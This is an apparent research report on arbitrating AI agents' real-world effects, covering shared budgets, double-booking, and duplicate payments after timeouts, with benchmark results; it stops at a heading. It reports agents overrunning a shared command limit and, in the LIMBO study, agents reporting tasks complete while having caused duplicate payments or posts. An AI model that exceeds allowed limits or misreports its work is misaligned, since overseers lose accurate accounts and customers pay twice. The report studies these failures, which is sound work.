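# Shared arbitration of bookings, payments and other real-world effects of AI agents

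## What does it mean to arbitrate the real-world effects of AI agents?

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it call tools and so act on other systems. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives telephone calls and online purchases as typical actions, and contrasts agents with chatbots, which deal only with their users. Card networks already promote payments that agents initiate, for example for flights and hotels, as *TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) notes. When several agents book, pay and send messages for one organisation, they need a component, called an arbiter, to decide which of their actions go ahead, in what order and within which limits. Arbitration here means deciding on actions before and while they take effect, rather than the legal settlement of disputes.

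In a hypothetical example, a travel firm's flight agent and hotel agent share a $1,000 budget for one customer's trip. The flight agent finds a non-refundable ticket for $600, and the hotel agent finds a refundable room for $500. Either purchase fits the budget, but together they exceed it by $100. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent with 1,500 EUR to spend books a 900 EUR flight and a 700 EUR hotel in parallel. Both calls succeed. The program then cancels the hotel, leaving the traveller with a non-refundable flight.

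### One booking, from decision to reply

When the agent books the flight, the model chooses a ticket and writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool, such as a flight-booking function, and gives the flight number, passenger and price. Nothing outside the firm has changed yet. The program around the model, which developers call a harness or a runtime, turns the call into a request, a message to the airline's booking service that carries the firm's credentials. The airline is an external system, a service that the firm can call but cannot roll back. If the airline accepts the request, it issues the ticket and takes $600, and that change at the airline is the effect. The airline then replies with a confirmation number, and the harness adds the reply to the text that the model reads before its next step.

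According to *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026), a paper that describes a runtime for agents' tool calls, common agent frameworks treat an action as settled once the tool call returns. But the airline may receive the request and refuse it, or it may issue the ticket and the network may lose the reply, leaving the firm with a ticket it has no record of. Nandi and colleagues therefore define an effect as the execution of a payment, distinct from both the request and the receipt. In their opening case, a hotel agent requests a $200 payment, no reply arrives in time, and the business pauses the agent. The pause stops new requests, but the old one may still be in the payment provider's queue and may go through minutes later. It is an in-flight request, meaning one that has been sent and not answered but can still take effect.

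Trofimov and Novikov record what happened in the world separately from what the runtime observed. In their model, a payment either took place or did not, and "unknown" describes only the runtime's observation. They add that a booking call looks like a single step to the caller but is a workflow with hidden steps for the provider. If something in that workflow times out, the caller cannot confirm the outcome.

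An agent learns what its tool call did only from the reply. *CoAgent* (2026), which presents a method for controlling agents that work at the same time, treats tool calls as the only way an agent can observe or change anything outside its own context. The firm has somewhat more control, because its harness sits between the tool call and the request. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, says that models propose actions and the harness decides which tool calls take effect. An arbiter belongs between the tool call and the request, because once the request has been sent, the firm can only send another one, which may not help.

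### Why a purchase differs from a file

Much of what computer science has learned about programs that share data also applies to agents that edit the same files. A harness can copy a file before an agent touches it, keep the edits in a temporary version, compare them with another agent's edits, and restore the old version if something goes wrong. These steps depend on how much access the harness has. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observe that undo is feasible in a file system or database where the runtime has full administrative rights, but much less so in a service such as Gmail, where the runtime can use only the operations the service offers. For deleted emails, they suggest that the runtime save a local copy first. Saving a copy of an airline booking, however, would not recover the money spent on the ticket.

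*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) assumes that updates to the agents' shared internal store take effect together or not at all. It does not assume this for emails, payments and calls to outside services, which go out one after another while the operation is still running. If the operation then aborts, the store shows no trace of it, but any email already sent remains in the customer's inbox.

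*CoAgent* groups files, database tables and external service endpoints as named resources that agents change through a small set of verbs. This fairly describes how a tool call looks from the agent's side, but it leaves out who has the power to restore the earlier state, which matters more for the travel firm than the form of the call. Outsiders also see an external effect as soon as it happens. While the firm holds a hotel room, another guest may find the hotel full, and a later cancellation does not bring that guest back.

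### Which effects can wait, and which can be reversed

Mohammadi and colleagues classify effects by timing and reversibility. The runtime can hold back a bufferable effect, such as a write to a local file, and apply it later, whereas an externalized effect has already reached the outside system. An effect is also classed as reversible, reversible at a cost, or irreversible, which means that no later action can fully remove it.

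The classification determines how their runtime handles a call. The runtime lets reversible actions run at once. If the larger task fails, it compensates for them with later actions, such as refunds, that counteract their effects without restoring the exact earlier state. It holds local changes in a buffer. When a call is irreversible, such as an email or a transfer, the runtime tells the agent that the call is queued and releases it only when the whole group of actions is allowed to become final. Their example has a refundable flight hold, a hotel reservation with a cancellation fee, and a confirmation email. This report adds the non-refundable ticket in the table below, sorted by the same criteria.

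| Action | Can the firm hold it back? | Can the firm reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Seat hold | Only by not asking; the hold exists at the airline as soon as the airline accepts | Yes, by releasing it or letting it expire |
| Refundable room | Only by not booking; the hotel sees the booking at once | Yes, at a cost if the hotel charges a cancellation fee |
| Non-refundable ticket | Yes, by delaying the request, at the risk that the fare or the seat goes | No |
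| Confirmation email | Yes, in the firm's own outgoing queue | No, once it has gone |

The ticket and the email belong to the same class, but delaying the ticket can cause much more trouble. Nothing in the trip depends on the email, so the firm can send it last. Other steps may depend on the ticket, and a notice that the purchase is "queued" contains no confirmation number and does not fix the fare. Trofimov and Novikov point out that holding an action back to check it against a limit works only where the runtime can observe the relevant values without causing the effect. Price quotes and temporary holds make this possible, but negotiation does not, because an agent can learn how the other side will respond to an offer only by making it.

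An action's class also depends on its terms and timing. The same hotel booking may be free to cancel until Tuesday and irreversible on Wednesday. Patil and colleagues make a similar observation about email, which some services let users recall only for a short time. Someone therefore has to classify each call correctly, and in *Atomix* that is whoever writes the adapter, the code that wraps each tool. The claim that the system keeps irreversible actions from escaping covers only those that the adapter has classified correctly.

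Tools provide little help with this. Trofimov and Novikov surveyed 98,291 tools on public servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. The protocol has an optional field in which a server can flag a tool as destructive. Only 12.9% of the tools had a meaningful value in this field, which does not apply to tools that only read data, and 3.1% declared a destructive operation. None of the standard annotations describes cancellation terms. The survey covers what servers declare, and some tools may behave more safely than their descriptions suggest, but an arbiter that reads only the declarations cannot detect this.

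An effect commits when it becomes final or visible to others. An email becomes both at once, but a refundable room booking is visible before it is final, and the literature differs on which moment counts as the commit. In *Cordon* (2026), another transaction system for agents, an external effect commits when the runtime dispatches it to a service or a user. In *Atomix*, it commits at final settlement, when the runtime releases whatever it was holding and accepts as final the reversible bookings it has already made. The hotel room would commit on dispatch under *Cordon* and perhaps several minutes later under *Atomix*, after the flight has gone through. Any comparison of the two systems' guarantees has to account for this difference.

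### Where the problem comes from

The problem predates language models. Jim Gray, who did much of the founding work on database transactions, described it while at Tandem Computers. A transaction is a group of actions that either all take effect or leave no trace. In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) separated "protected" actions, such as ordinary database updates, which the system can and must undo if the transaction fails, from "real" actions, which nobody can undo. (He called actions that need no undoing, such as those on temporary files, "unprotected".) His examples of real actions were operating cash dispensers and airplane wings. Lindsay, in *Jim Gray at IBM*, a 2008 account by a colleague, adds firing a missile, for which the compensation could be to "debit quantity on hand and send apologies". Gray's remedy was to have the system log the real action and carry it out only when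 the transaction commits, which is essentially what *Atomix* does with the confirmation email.

Gray also described a case where this stops working. A (human) travel agent arranges flights, cars and hotels with separate companies. The customer thinks of the trip as one transaction, but the airline treats its part as a complete transaction, which the travel agent cannot unilaterally abort afterwards. Gray wrote that the concept "crumbles under this example". He proposed that the system record a compensating transaction for each completed step and run these if the customer cancelled. If all else failed, the compensating transaction might just send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this".

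Language-model agents revived the question. Patil and colleagues argued in 2024 that people find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the action in advance, so a runtime should let agents act and give users an undo. For actions that cannot be undone, they proposed "damage confinement", which in practice meant limiting permissions, for example letting an agent read email but not send it. In 2025, Chan and colleagues proposed rollback infrastructure, meaning shared mechanisms for voiding or undoing what an agent did, much as banks void fraudulent payments. They expected resistance from businesses that would have to honour the reversals, since merchants cannot forecast demand if orders are reversed at unpredictable rates. They also saw a moral hazard, because easy reversal weakens the incentive to supervise agents, and suggested insurance premiums or deductibles to counter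 it. Rollback remains uncommon in research on agents. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) coded 435 works related to agents that keep state between sessions, and call rollback the rarest capability in the cycle they describe.

Neither undo nor permissions would have protected the travel firm's budget. The airline offers no way to undo the ticket purchase. Each agent may well have permission to spend up to $1,000, and each stays within that amount. But the firm's limit applies to their combined spending, so something has to check both requests together.

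### What an arbiter does and what it needs

An arbiter can admit an action, delay it, order it relative to others, refuse it, or trigger compensation for an effect that has already happened. On the firm's trip, it might admit the room booking at once because the firm can cancel it. It might delay the ticket purchase until the hotel has answered, and place the confirmation email after both. With $500 committed to the room, it would refuse the $600 ticket, and the flight agent could look for one at $500 or less. If there were no such flight, the arbiter would trigger cancellation of the room. Compensation is the only measure that comes after the effect and the only one that depends on the hotel's terms.

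To do any of this, the arbiter needs authority over the route, so every path to an effect must pass through it. Engineers call this complete mediation. If the hotel agent also pays through a browser with the company card saved in it, the arbiter's count of the budget will be wrong, and the arbiter can't detect the error. Nandi and colleagues treat any second credential, or any human operator who can cause a payment, as a way around the arbiter. They don't consider signed reports from the agents a substitute, because a signature identifies who made a report but doesn't show whether payments are missing from it. *Atomix* also assumes complete mediation. This seems to us the hardest requirement to meet in an ordinary company, where cards and passwords tend to multiply.

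The arbiter also needs information about outcomes. Suppose it has admitted a $600 airline ticket purchase and received no reply, so the remaining budget is either $1,000 or $400. It can stay within the limit by counting the $600 as spent until it gets evidence that the purchase failed. Nandi and colleagues distinguish this state, in which reserved funds cover every possible debit, from one in which somebody knows what was paid. While the $600 is reserved, the arbiter may refuse a $500 room even though the airline never issued the ticket.

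Finally, arbitration needs a rule for deciding between conflicting requests, and no rule is neutral. *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* (2026) examines this in simulated spaces where several agents ask for the same cell or for an object with limited capacity. Each request is valid alone, but they cannot all succeed. Granting requests in the order the agents respond can change who gets access even when their intentions stay the same. Rejecting every conflicting request removes the effect of order but may prevent useful activity. The simulations involve no money, but the dilemma applies fairly well to the trip budget. Under a first-come rule, the customer gets only a flight or only a hotel, depending on which agent was quicker, and if all conflicting requests are rejected, the customer gets neither. A firm's measurements of how well its agents book trips therefore depend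 partly on its arbitration rule.

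## What goes wrong when each agent manages only its own actions?

Agents can each make a correct decision and still produce a wrong result together. If the travel firm's flight and hotel agents each check only their own price against the shared $1,000 budget, one can buy a $620 ticket and the other can book a $450 room, bringing the trip to $1,070.

The simplest failure is that agents overspend a limit. They can also promise the same item to two customers, carry out the same task twice, or leave bookings in place for plans they have dropped.

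### A shared limit is overspent

Heng states the budget problem as a proposition. If two or more agents share a budget B of at least 1 and each checks only its own spending, two of them can each make a purchase that is valid from the same starting state, even though the purchases together exceed B. Further checks between the agents do not help as long as no agent can see the total.

Some rules hold even when each agent checks only its own actions. If the firm requires a passenger name on every booking, for example, each agent can check its own bookings and the combined set will also satisfy the rule. Database researchers call such a rule invariant-confluent, meaning that if separate changes each satisfy it, the combined result does too. A cap on total spending is not invariant-confluent, so the agents have to coordinate or divide the budget in advance.

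The proposition shows only that agents can overspend. If the hotel agent had checked again after the ticket purchase, it would have seen $380 left and could have chosen a cheaper room. In Study IV of *Global Coherence* (November 2026), Heng tested whether agents stay within a shared limit when they can see how much of it they have used.

The study used TeamBench, a benchmark in which a Planner, an Executor and a Verifier work on a task together. One task allows the whole team 20 command runs. Every agent used the same model, GPT-6 Sol, and each condition had five runs. Ordinary teams went over the limit in all five, issuing between 57 and 72 commands. When the agents could see the live count, the median fell from 70 commands to 29, but four of the five teams still went over. In another condition, the harness kept the count and blocked every command after the twentieth. All five of those teams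 ran exactly 20 commands and attempted between 1 and 32 more.

The proposition alone does not explain why four teams exceeded the budget even though they could see the count, because agents that read an up-to-date total and act in turn could stop at 20. Heng's explanation is that each agent had good reasons for its next command, but none was responsible for the total. A single agent with the same budget stayed within it in all five runs, which fits this explanation, although Heng treats the single agent as a reference point, not a controlled comparison.

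Enforcing the limit did not lower the average task score. Fixed quotas of 14 commands for the Executor and 6 for the Verifier also worked, and no team exceeded the limit in five runs. But quotas are less flexible. If the travel firm gave $600 to flights and $400 to hotels, it would refuse a $620 ticket even when the hotel agent had found a room for $380 and the trip would cost exactly $1,000.

With only five runs per condition, four failures are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an underlying failure rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. The budget result also comes from one model and one task, and its sole author works at a company, Tote AI. The absence of failures under enforcement depends less on sample size, because the harness makes a twenty-first command impossible. The finding that showing agents the count is not enough is less certain, although a second set of five runs with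 a live counter again produced four failures.

In an earlier round of the same study, a guard meant to enforce a limit made no difference over 27 runs because it counted entries in an internal ledger, while the limit applied to shell commands. Teams issued between 22 and 67 shell commands. An arbiter for the travel firm could make the same mistake by adding up room rates but leaving out the taxes the hotel collects.

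### One item is promised twice

If two agents request the last seat on a flight, usually one gets a ticket and the other is refused, because the airline's own system assigns the seat. The firm running the agents has no such protection when it promises customers something it holds itself. Suppose it holds one room in a full hotel. Two agents see in the firm's records that the room is free, and each offers it to a different customer. If both then enter their customer's name in the record, the second name replaces the first without an error message.

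*S-Bus* (2026), a paper on state that agents share, defines this as a race in which two agents read the same version of a record, each prepares a valid change, and both commit on the assumption that the version is still current. Jiang (2026), in *Context Lake*, argues that later reconciliation cannot restore a coherent history once the conflicting decisions have had irreversible effects. Jiang illustrates the argument with an invented warehouse but reports no experiments that test it. Jiang's employer is building the kind of product the paper recommends.

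A single agent can also promise the same item twice. *OutfitterBench* (Huang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) has language models run a simulated outdoor-equipment rental shop for 200 days. The shop starts with 3,000 yuan and 27 pieces of equipment, can buy more, and receives about 1,100 reservation requests. Walk-in customers draw on the same stock, and returned equipment needs cleaning and cannot go out again until the next day at the earliest. The model starts each day in a new session and knows about earlier days only through the business records, its saved notes and a handover message. When the model confirms a booking, the shop records it without checking whether the equipment will be available.

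The researchers ran seven models once in each of two simulated worlds. They also ran Calendar, a fixed set of rules that accepts a booking only if it should earn money and creates no projected conflict with existing ones. All 14 model runs reached the end of the season, and 10 increased the value of the business. The table gives averages over the two worlds. Reliability is the share of bookings fulfilled, excluding those that customers cancelled for their own reasons. The last column covers confirmations that affected equipment needed for existing bookings, and shows the share that left one of those bookings with a projected shortage.

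| Manager | Value created (CNY) | Reliability | Confirmations that left an earlier booking short |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6.1 Sol | +2,557 | 95.9% | 1.6% |
| Calendar (fixed rules) | +1,120 | 91.7% | not measured |
| GPT 6 Luna | +947 | 93.8% | 4.7% |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | +736 | 84.6% | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +636 | 90.7% | 2.2% |
| Kimi K3 | +155 | 80.7% | 20.5% |
| GLM 5.2 | −231 | 72.6% | 16.6% |
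| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −573 | 79.1% | 19.6% |

Only GPT 6.1 Sol beat the fixed rules in both worlds, and four models lost to them in both. Calendar took fewer bookings and kept its costs low, so its score does not show how much checking for conflicts helped. With only one run per world, the ranking could also change if the runs were repeated.

Sol, the best manager, still double-booked the shop's only long-running lantern. On day 78 it accepted a booking for days 90 to 92. On day 82 it looked up that booking, then accepted another for days 89 to 92 and described the new offer as supportable. It noticed the overlap on day 88 and tried to renegotiate the first booking, but failed. The second customer collected the lantern on day 89, and the next day the shop cancelled the first booking and paid 40.50 CNY in compensation. Late returns and cleaning delays did not cause the conflict, since the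 rental dates themselves overlapped.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made a different mistake. It had confirmed a booking for three chairs but had only one ready, and the other two were due back on the day of the pickup. It had applied the cleaning rule correctly in earlier decisions, but this time it took the existing confirmation as evidence that chairs could go out on the day they came back. The two chairs returned on time but were still being cleaned when the customer came for them. A confirmed booking doesn't prove that stock is available, and an agent that assumes it does can go on to confirm more bookings that can't be filled.

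### Two agents do the same task

Suppose the customer asks for a hotel room in the firm's chat window and repeats the request by email. A different agent handles each message. Each checks the trip record, sees no room booked, and books one. The hotel receives two valid bookings from a regular client and has no reason to refuse either.

Repetition is harmless for some actions. *CoAgent* distinguishes writes that replace a value from writes that build on what is already there. Setting the customer's meal preference to "vegetarian" twice has the same effect as setting it once, but repeating a booking, payment or email creates a duplicate. A single agent can cause a duplicate by retrying after a lost reply, but then the two requests are usually identical. Two agents working separately may choose different hotels, so a search for identical requests would miss the duplicate booking.

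### Abandoned alternatives leave bookings behind

To save time, an agent may plan two versions of a trip in parallel, one leaving on Friday and one on Saturday. Each version includes a real hotel booking, because someone else could take the room while the agent compares the two. If the agent chooses Friday and nothing cancels the Saturday booking, the customer may pay for both.

Mohammadi and colleagues list such leftovers among the gaps in current agent frameworks, which often recover from a failed plan by restoring a saved copy of the agent's state. Restoring that copy does not cancel the hotel booking, and it may make the booking harder to find, because the agent's restored context predates the booking and contains no record of it. An abandoned booking can also cause the first failure again, because the Saturday room uses up part of the $1,000 and an agent with no record of it will overestimate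 what is left.

### Evidence from working software

The command budget and the rental shop are artificial settings. A case closer to ordinary use comes from deer-flow, an agent application by ByteDance. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* uses the project's own regression test to reproduce a defect from an open issue, in which one update silently disappears. This confirms a real software defect, but it doesn't show that any customer paid twice.

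*CoAgent* reports a measured case on Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers. One agent had to find and repair every service running a faulty version, while another had to prepare a trial copy of one of those services. The first agent listed the services to repair, and the second then copied one before it was repaired. The copy was not on the list, so both agents reported success while a faulty copy was ready to receive live traffic. The agents had written to different objects, so a rule against editing the same object would not have prevented the error. Each had acted on information that went out of date, much as a booking agent might use a travel date that the customer has since changed.

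*CoAgent* tested uncoordinated agents on ten workloads in which they competed for the same resources, and they reached a correct result in only 13% of trials. The researchers chose those workloads for their conflicts, so the figure does not apply to ordinary use. The paper also cites an audit of over 200 multi-agent runs that attributed more than a third of failures to misalignment between agents. That category includes agents acting on the same resource without knowing of each other, but it is much broader.

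These figures do not show how often deployed agents have double-booked a room, paid a bill twice or overspent a budget. Heng names how often such failures occur naturally as the next question for research. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) expect the exposure to grow as firms' agents begin to deal with those of customers and suppliers. They also acknowledge gaps in the evidence on how such systems fail. For now, a firm would probably learn more about its own risk by counting conflicts in its booking records than by using a rate from a benchmark.

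### Would a better model or more context be enough?

Some of the results support the idea that these failures come from weak models or narrow views, and that a stronger model with the whole situation in its context would avoid them. In the rental shop, confirmations by Sol, Luna and Opus left an earlier booking short about 2% to 5% of the time, compared with 14% to 20% for the other four models.

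In another of Heng's experiments, agents matched terms across several structured vocabularies. A single agent that saw all the candidate matches left no hidden conflicts in 40 tasks. When separate agents each saw only one pair of vocabularies, hidden conflicts remained in 9 of 40 tasks, and checking the pairs one at a time found none of them. Similarly, a single agent that booked the whole trip for the travel firm would probably notice that $620 and $450 add up to more than $1,000.

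Heng also tested the effects of better reasoning and more information separately. A model read a log of 60 changes to a shared setting and had to name the current version. It solved all 40 tasks when it could see the last event, but only 12 to 17 when that event was hidden, compared with about 13 expected from guessing. More reasoning effort, a second agent as verifier and a majority vote each failed to raise the score significantly above chance. Adding one sentence that named the current version restored the score to 40 of 40. The failures were expected, because Heng designed the hidden-event tasks so that nobody could infer the answer, but they show that extra reasoning can't replace a missing fact. In this respect, the reply is right that more context would help but wrong that better models would.

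Giving agents more context also has a limit, because it cannot show the flight agent a hotel purchase that has not happened yet. If both agents read the balance before either pays, both correctly see $1,000. They could message each other before buying, but they would need a rule for who buys first, and the other would have to wait. This arrangement amounts to an arbiter that works only as long as both agents comply. Using a single agent avoids the race but gives up parallel work, and it does not stop agents serving different customers from competing for the same held room.

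Agents also do not reliably act on what they can see. The TeamBench teams could see the live count and mostly exceeded the limit. Sol, the strongest of the seven managers, had access to both lantern bookings and shared the shop with no other agent. A low error rate may be acceptable for refundable rooms but is harder to accept for nonrefundable tickets. A simple projection of stock against bookings could detect the lantern conflict without a better model. When Huang and colleagues replayed the decision through this projection, it immediately showed a shortage if the second booking was accepted, and showed the first booking covered if the second was declined.

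## Why can an agent not simply check whether its action took effect?

Suppose the flight agent asks an airline for a non-refundable $600 ticket, and the harness gives up after 30 seconds without a reply. The agent could look at the airline's list of charges and pay again only if the charge is missing. This works for some failures, but in others the second payment leaves the customer with two tickets, even though the list was accurate and the charge was missing when the agent checked.

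A timeout means only that no reply arrived in time. At least four different things may have happened at the airline.

| What happened to the request | What a lookup shows now | If the agent sends it again | If the agent leaves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never ran and never will | No charge | One ticket | No ticket |
| It ran, but the network lost the reply | The charge, or nothing if the list is behind | Two tickets | One ticket |
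| It is still in flight and will run later | No charge | Two tickets | One ticket |
| It ran in part, issuing one of two tickets ordered | One charge | Three tickets instead of two | One ticket instead of two |

A lookup that returns "not found" is consistent with the first three rows. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), a test of how models decide after a timeout, derives a strict rule from this. Unless the provider guarantees that a repeat will have no further effect, an agent may retry only if the evidence it has seen rules out both that the original action has taken effect and that it will later. A "not found" result rules out neither. The test counts a retry that breaks this rule as unjustified even when it causes no duplicate, because the agent would have made the same choice in cases where it does.

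### The Two Generals problem

Computer scientists have studied a closely related problem since the 1970s. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes two divisions of an army camped on separate hills. They win if they attack at the same time, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have no plan in advance, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, who needs an hour for the trip and may get lost or be captured. The problem is to work out how long the generals need to agree on an attack if, on this particular night, the messenger always gets through.

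The two generals can never coordinate an attack. The proof is by induction on the number of messages delivered before the attack. If none are delivered, the second general knows of no plan, so a joint attack is impossible. Now suppose that *k* messages are too few but *k* + 1 are enough. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since neither general ever attacks alone, the other must attack even if that message is lost. So *k* messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption. *Common knowledge revisited* concludes that under any correct protocol, neither general ever attacks.

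Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026), in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, give a modern version in which each computer starts with a 0 or a 1 and must output a 0 or a 1 after a fixed number of rounds. All outputs must match. If any computer starts with 0, all must output 0. If all start with 1 and every message arrives, all must output 1. No deterministic algorithm can meet these three conditions when any message may be lost. If the computers may toss coins that don't influence which messages get lost, an older algorithm by Varghese and Lynch reduces the chance of disagreement to 1/*R* after *R* rounds, which is still 10% after ten rounds. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that no algorithm can do better under the same assumption.

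The theorem means that no exchange of messages can guarantee that the airline issues a ticket exactly when the travel firm records one. But the firm's problem is easier than the generals', because the ticket can exist for a while before the firm hears of it, and the firm needs nothing more once a confirmation arrives, even if the airline doesn't know that it arrived. The Two Generals result therefore leaves open whether the firm could check afterwards and retry safely.

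### Why checking and then retrying can pay twice

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that an agent cannot reliably check whether its action took effect unless something limits how long a request can stay in flight. Proposition 1 considers a request that times out at a service that cannot recognise repeats. In one case the request never runs, and in the other it runs after a delay δ. Lookups may also lag, showing an effect only after a further time λ. The agent may read, wait and retry in any pattern, as long as its decisions depend only on what it observes. If its policy is certain to complete the task within time *T* in the first case, the same policy is certain to produce a duplicate in the second whenever δ is greater than *T* + λ.

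The proof has four steps:

1. In the first world, the agent can complete the task only by sending the request again, so it does this no later than *T* after the timeout.
2. In the second world, every lookup returns the same result as in the first until the original request has run and its effect has become visible, which takes δ + λ.
3. If δ is greater than *T* + λ, this happens after the retry. Up to that point the agent has seen exactly the same things in both worlds, so it retries in both.
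4. In the second world, the original request then runs as well.

The third step needs only δ + λ to be greater than *T*, so a slow lookup can expose the firm to duplicates from shorter delays than the proposition states. An agent that waits longer, with a larger *T*, can tolerate longer delays, but for any finite *T* some delay is long enough to cause a duplicate. The agent can avoid the duplicate by never retrying, much as the generals can avoid a lone attack by never attacking, but then the customer gets no ticket in the first world.

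Here is how it might happen to the flight agent, with a request that arrives 90 seconds late.

| Time | What the agent sees | What happens at the airline |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | It sends the $600 request | The request waits in a queue |
| 10:00:30 | A timeout | The request is still waiting |
| 10:00:35 | An empty list of charges | Nothing; the list is correct |
| 10:00:40 | It sends the request again | The second request goes straight through |
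| 10:00:42 | A confirmation number | The airline issues a ticket and takes $600 |
| 10:00:50 | One charge on the list | Nothing; the list is correct again |
| 10:01:30 | Nothing, as it has reported the booking complete | The first request leaves the queue, and the airline issues a second ticket for $600 |

The trip has now cost $1,200, and no one has booked a hotel yet. The agent checked before and after retrying, and both checks were accurate. In one of Li's recorded runs, Claude Opus 5.5 did much the same with a product announcement on a simulated LinkedIn. When the post timed out, the model listed recent posts, posted again, listed recent posts once more, emailed the release team and reported the job complete. The original post went up 90 seconds after the model first sent it.

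An agent can rely on a check if the delay has a known limit. Suppose the airline guarantees that every request either runs or fails permanently within a time Δ. The agent can wait for Δ, wait a further λ for the list to catch up, and then check once. If the charge is still missing, it will never appear, and a retry is safe. With a two-minute limit and a three-minute lag, the agent has to wait five minutes, during which the fare may rise and the $600 cannot be used for anything else. Li notes that few services document such a limit.

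### What agents do after a timeout

To measure how often agents fall into this trap, Li built LIMBO, a benchmark with six simulated services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Agents carry out ordinary office tasks, such as charging several customers for an invoice and notifying the finance team. During a task, the benchmark injects one of twelve kinds of fault into one chosen call. These include timeouts before and after execution, requests that land late, half-finished batches, misleading server errors and requests that the network delivers twice.

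When two faults are meant to look the same, the agent gets identical responses. Li also tested whether agents could tell them apart. The agent's next action matched 87% of the time in pairs of runs that differed only in whether the timed-out request had gone through, compared with 82% for two runs of an identical situation.

LIMBO grades agents against a ledger of every effect that occurred, rather than relying on their reports. It counts a duplicate even if the agent later reverses it, because the customer still paid twice for a time. The study covers 25,930 episodes and nine models from five providers. Most episodes ran in a minimal harness, and the rest ran in three production harnesses (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI). The table shows the share of episodes with a duplicate in the main experiment, excluding one older model that completed only part of its runs.

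| Fault | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| The request ran but the reply was lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| The request ran but the service returned an error | 8% | 47% |
| The request was still in flight | 56% | about 70% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 75% |

In the first two rows, a lookup can usually show whether the action took effect, and the stronger models look before they retry. In the third row, a lookup finds nothing. With double delivery, the call returns an ordinary success, so the agent has no reason to look. All eight models had duplicates in 74% or 75% of double-delivery episodes, which suggests that the rate depends on how many of LIMBO's services accept repeats and hardly at all on the model.

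With late requests, the choice of model still matters somewhat. GPT-6 Astra produced duplicates in 25% of these episodes and Grok 4.7 in 72%, although the uncertainty on each figure is wide. In the 84 late-request episodes where the agent never sent the request again, there were almost no duplicates. In one of Li's examples, Astra referred the matter to a human operator instead of guessing.

Li also estimated how much each factor contributed. When a lookup could reveal what had happened, the model accounted for 53% of the explained variation in duplicates, and the tool's contract (the lookups and protection against repeats that the service offers) accounted for 30%. When a lookup could not reveal what had happened, the contract accounted for 81% and the model for 8%. The choice of harness made little difference, with duplicate rates of 27% to 30% in the three production harnesses and 26%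 in the minimal one. But one common harness feature, silently retrying failed calls before the model saw the error, reduced the share of faulty episodes that ended with the task done and no duplicates from 72% to 50%.

All of these rates are conditional on a fault that Li injected, so they don't measure how often a real payment request hangs for 90 seconds. The instructions also told agents to perform every action exactly once. When Li removed that sentence for six models, duplicates from late requests rose from 58% to 71%, so the figures may understate how often agents with ordinary instructions duplicate actions.

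### Agents usually report success

In the main experiment, 1,279 episodes produced a duplicate, and in 90% of them the agent reported the task as completed. LIMBO also asks agents to list any operation whose outcome they are unsure of. In 80% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported completion and listed nothing.

It is hard to blame the agent for some of these reports. After a double delivery, it has seen only success. After a late request, its retry has returned a confirmation and the lookup shows one effect, but the agent could still have reported that it never accounted for an earlier request. A travel firm that reads only its agents' summaries would have no reason to look for the second ticket. The agents also did not become more cautious when mistakes were harder to undo. They repeated irreversible actions, such as emails, without checking in 9.6% of ambiguous cases, compared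 with 6.3% for reversible ones, though the difference was too small for Li to draw a conclusion.

### Delayed and missing lookups

In LIMBO, the billing service shows new charges immediately, but the sent-mail folder can be two minutes behind. One social platform can be three minutes behind, and another has no list of posts. Real services have such delays too. Liu and colleagues cite Amazon's warning, in the documentation for its EC2 cloud servers, that changes may take time to appear.

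A lookup that returns delayed results can lead to a duplicate even when no request is still in progress. Among episodes where the request had already run and the agent checked before retrying, 13.4% ended in a duplicate when the lookup results were delayed, compared with 0.8% when they were current.

Agents tried to allow for these delays. After a late request, 123 agents waited at least a minute before sending it again, and every one created a duplicate. Nearly all were using delayed lookups. They waited for the documented lag but counted it from the error instead of from when the request took effect, which they couldn't know. On the platform with a three-minute lag, a post that takes effect after 90 seconds becomes visible at 270 seconds. An agent that gets a timeout at 30 seconds and then waits three minutes checks at 210 seconds, a minute too early.

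Frontier models did better with no lookup at all. After a fault in which the request had run or would run, they duplicated 13% of such requests without a lookup, compared with 28% with a current lookup and 31% with a delayed one. They asked the human operator in 87% of cases when they had nothing to check, but trusted the list when they had one. This result comes from a single platform and depends on an operator who can see what really happened to each failed request. An employee of the travel firm would have to phone the airline, whose staff might be looking at the same empty list.

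The same false confidence can come from the harness. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, propose a wrapper that checks the outside system before it allows any retry. The check can return true, false or unknown, and it covers the complete result, so an invoice record with no amount doesn't count as a finished job. They acknowledge that a small window for duplicates remains where the service cannot recognise repeats. The size of that window depends on how long requests stay in flight, which the wrapper can't determine from an empty list. Li tested a wrapper of the same kind and found that it barely changed the results of the strongest models, which were already checking for themselves.

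A more elaborate guard in Li's study made one model, GPT-6 Sol, perform worse. The guard notified the model that it would check before any identical retry. With late requests, the model's duplicates then rose from 50% to 71%, and it turned to the human operator in 3% of episodes instead of 12%.

### What waiting costs

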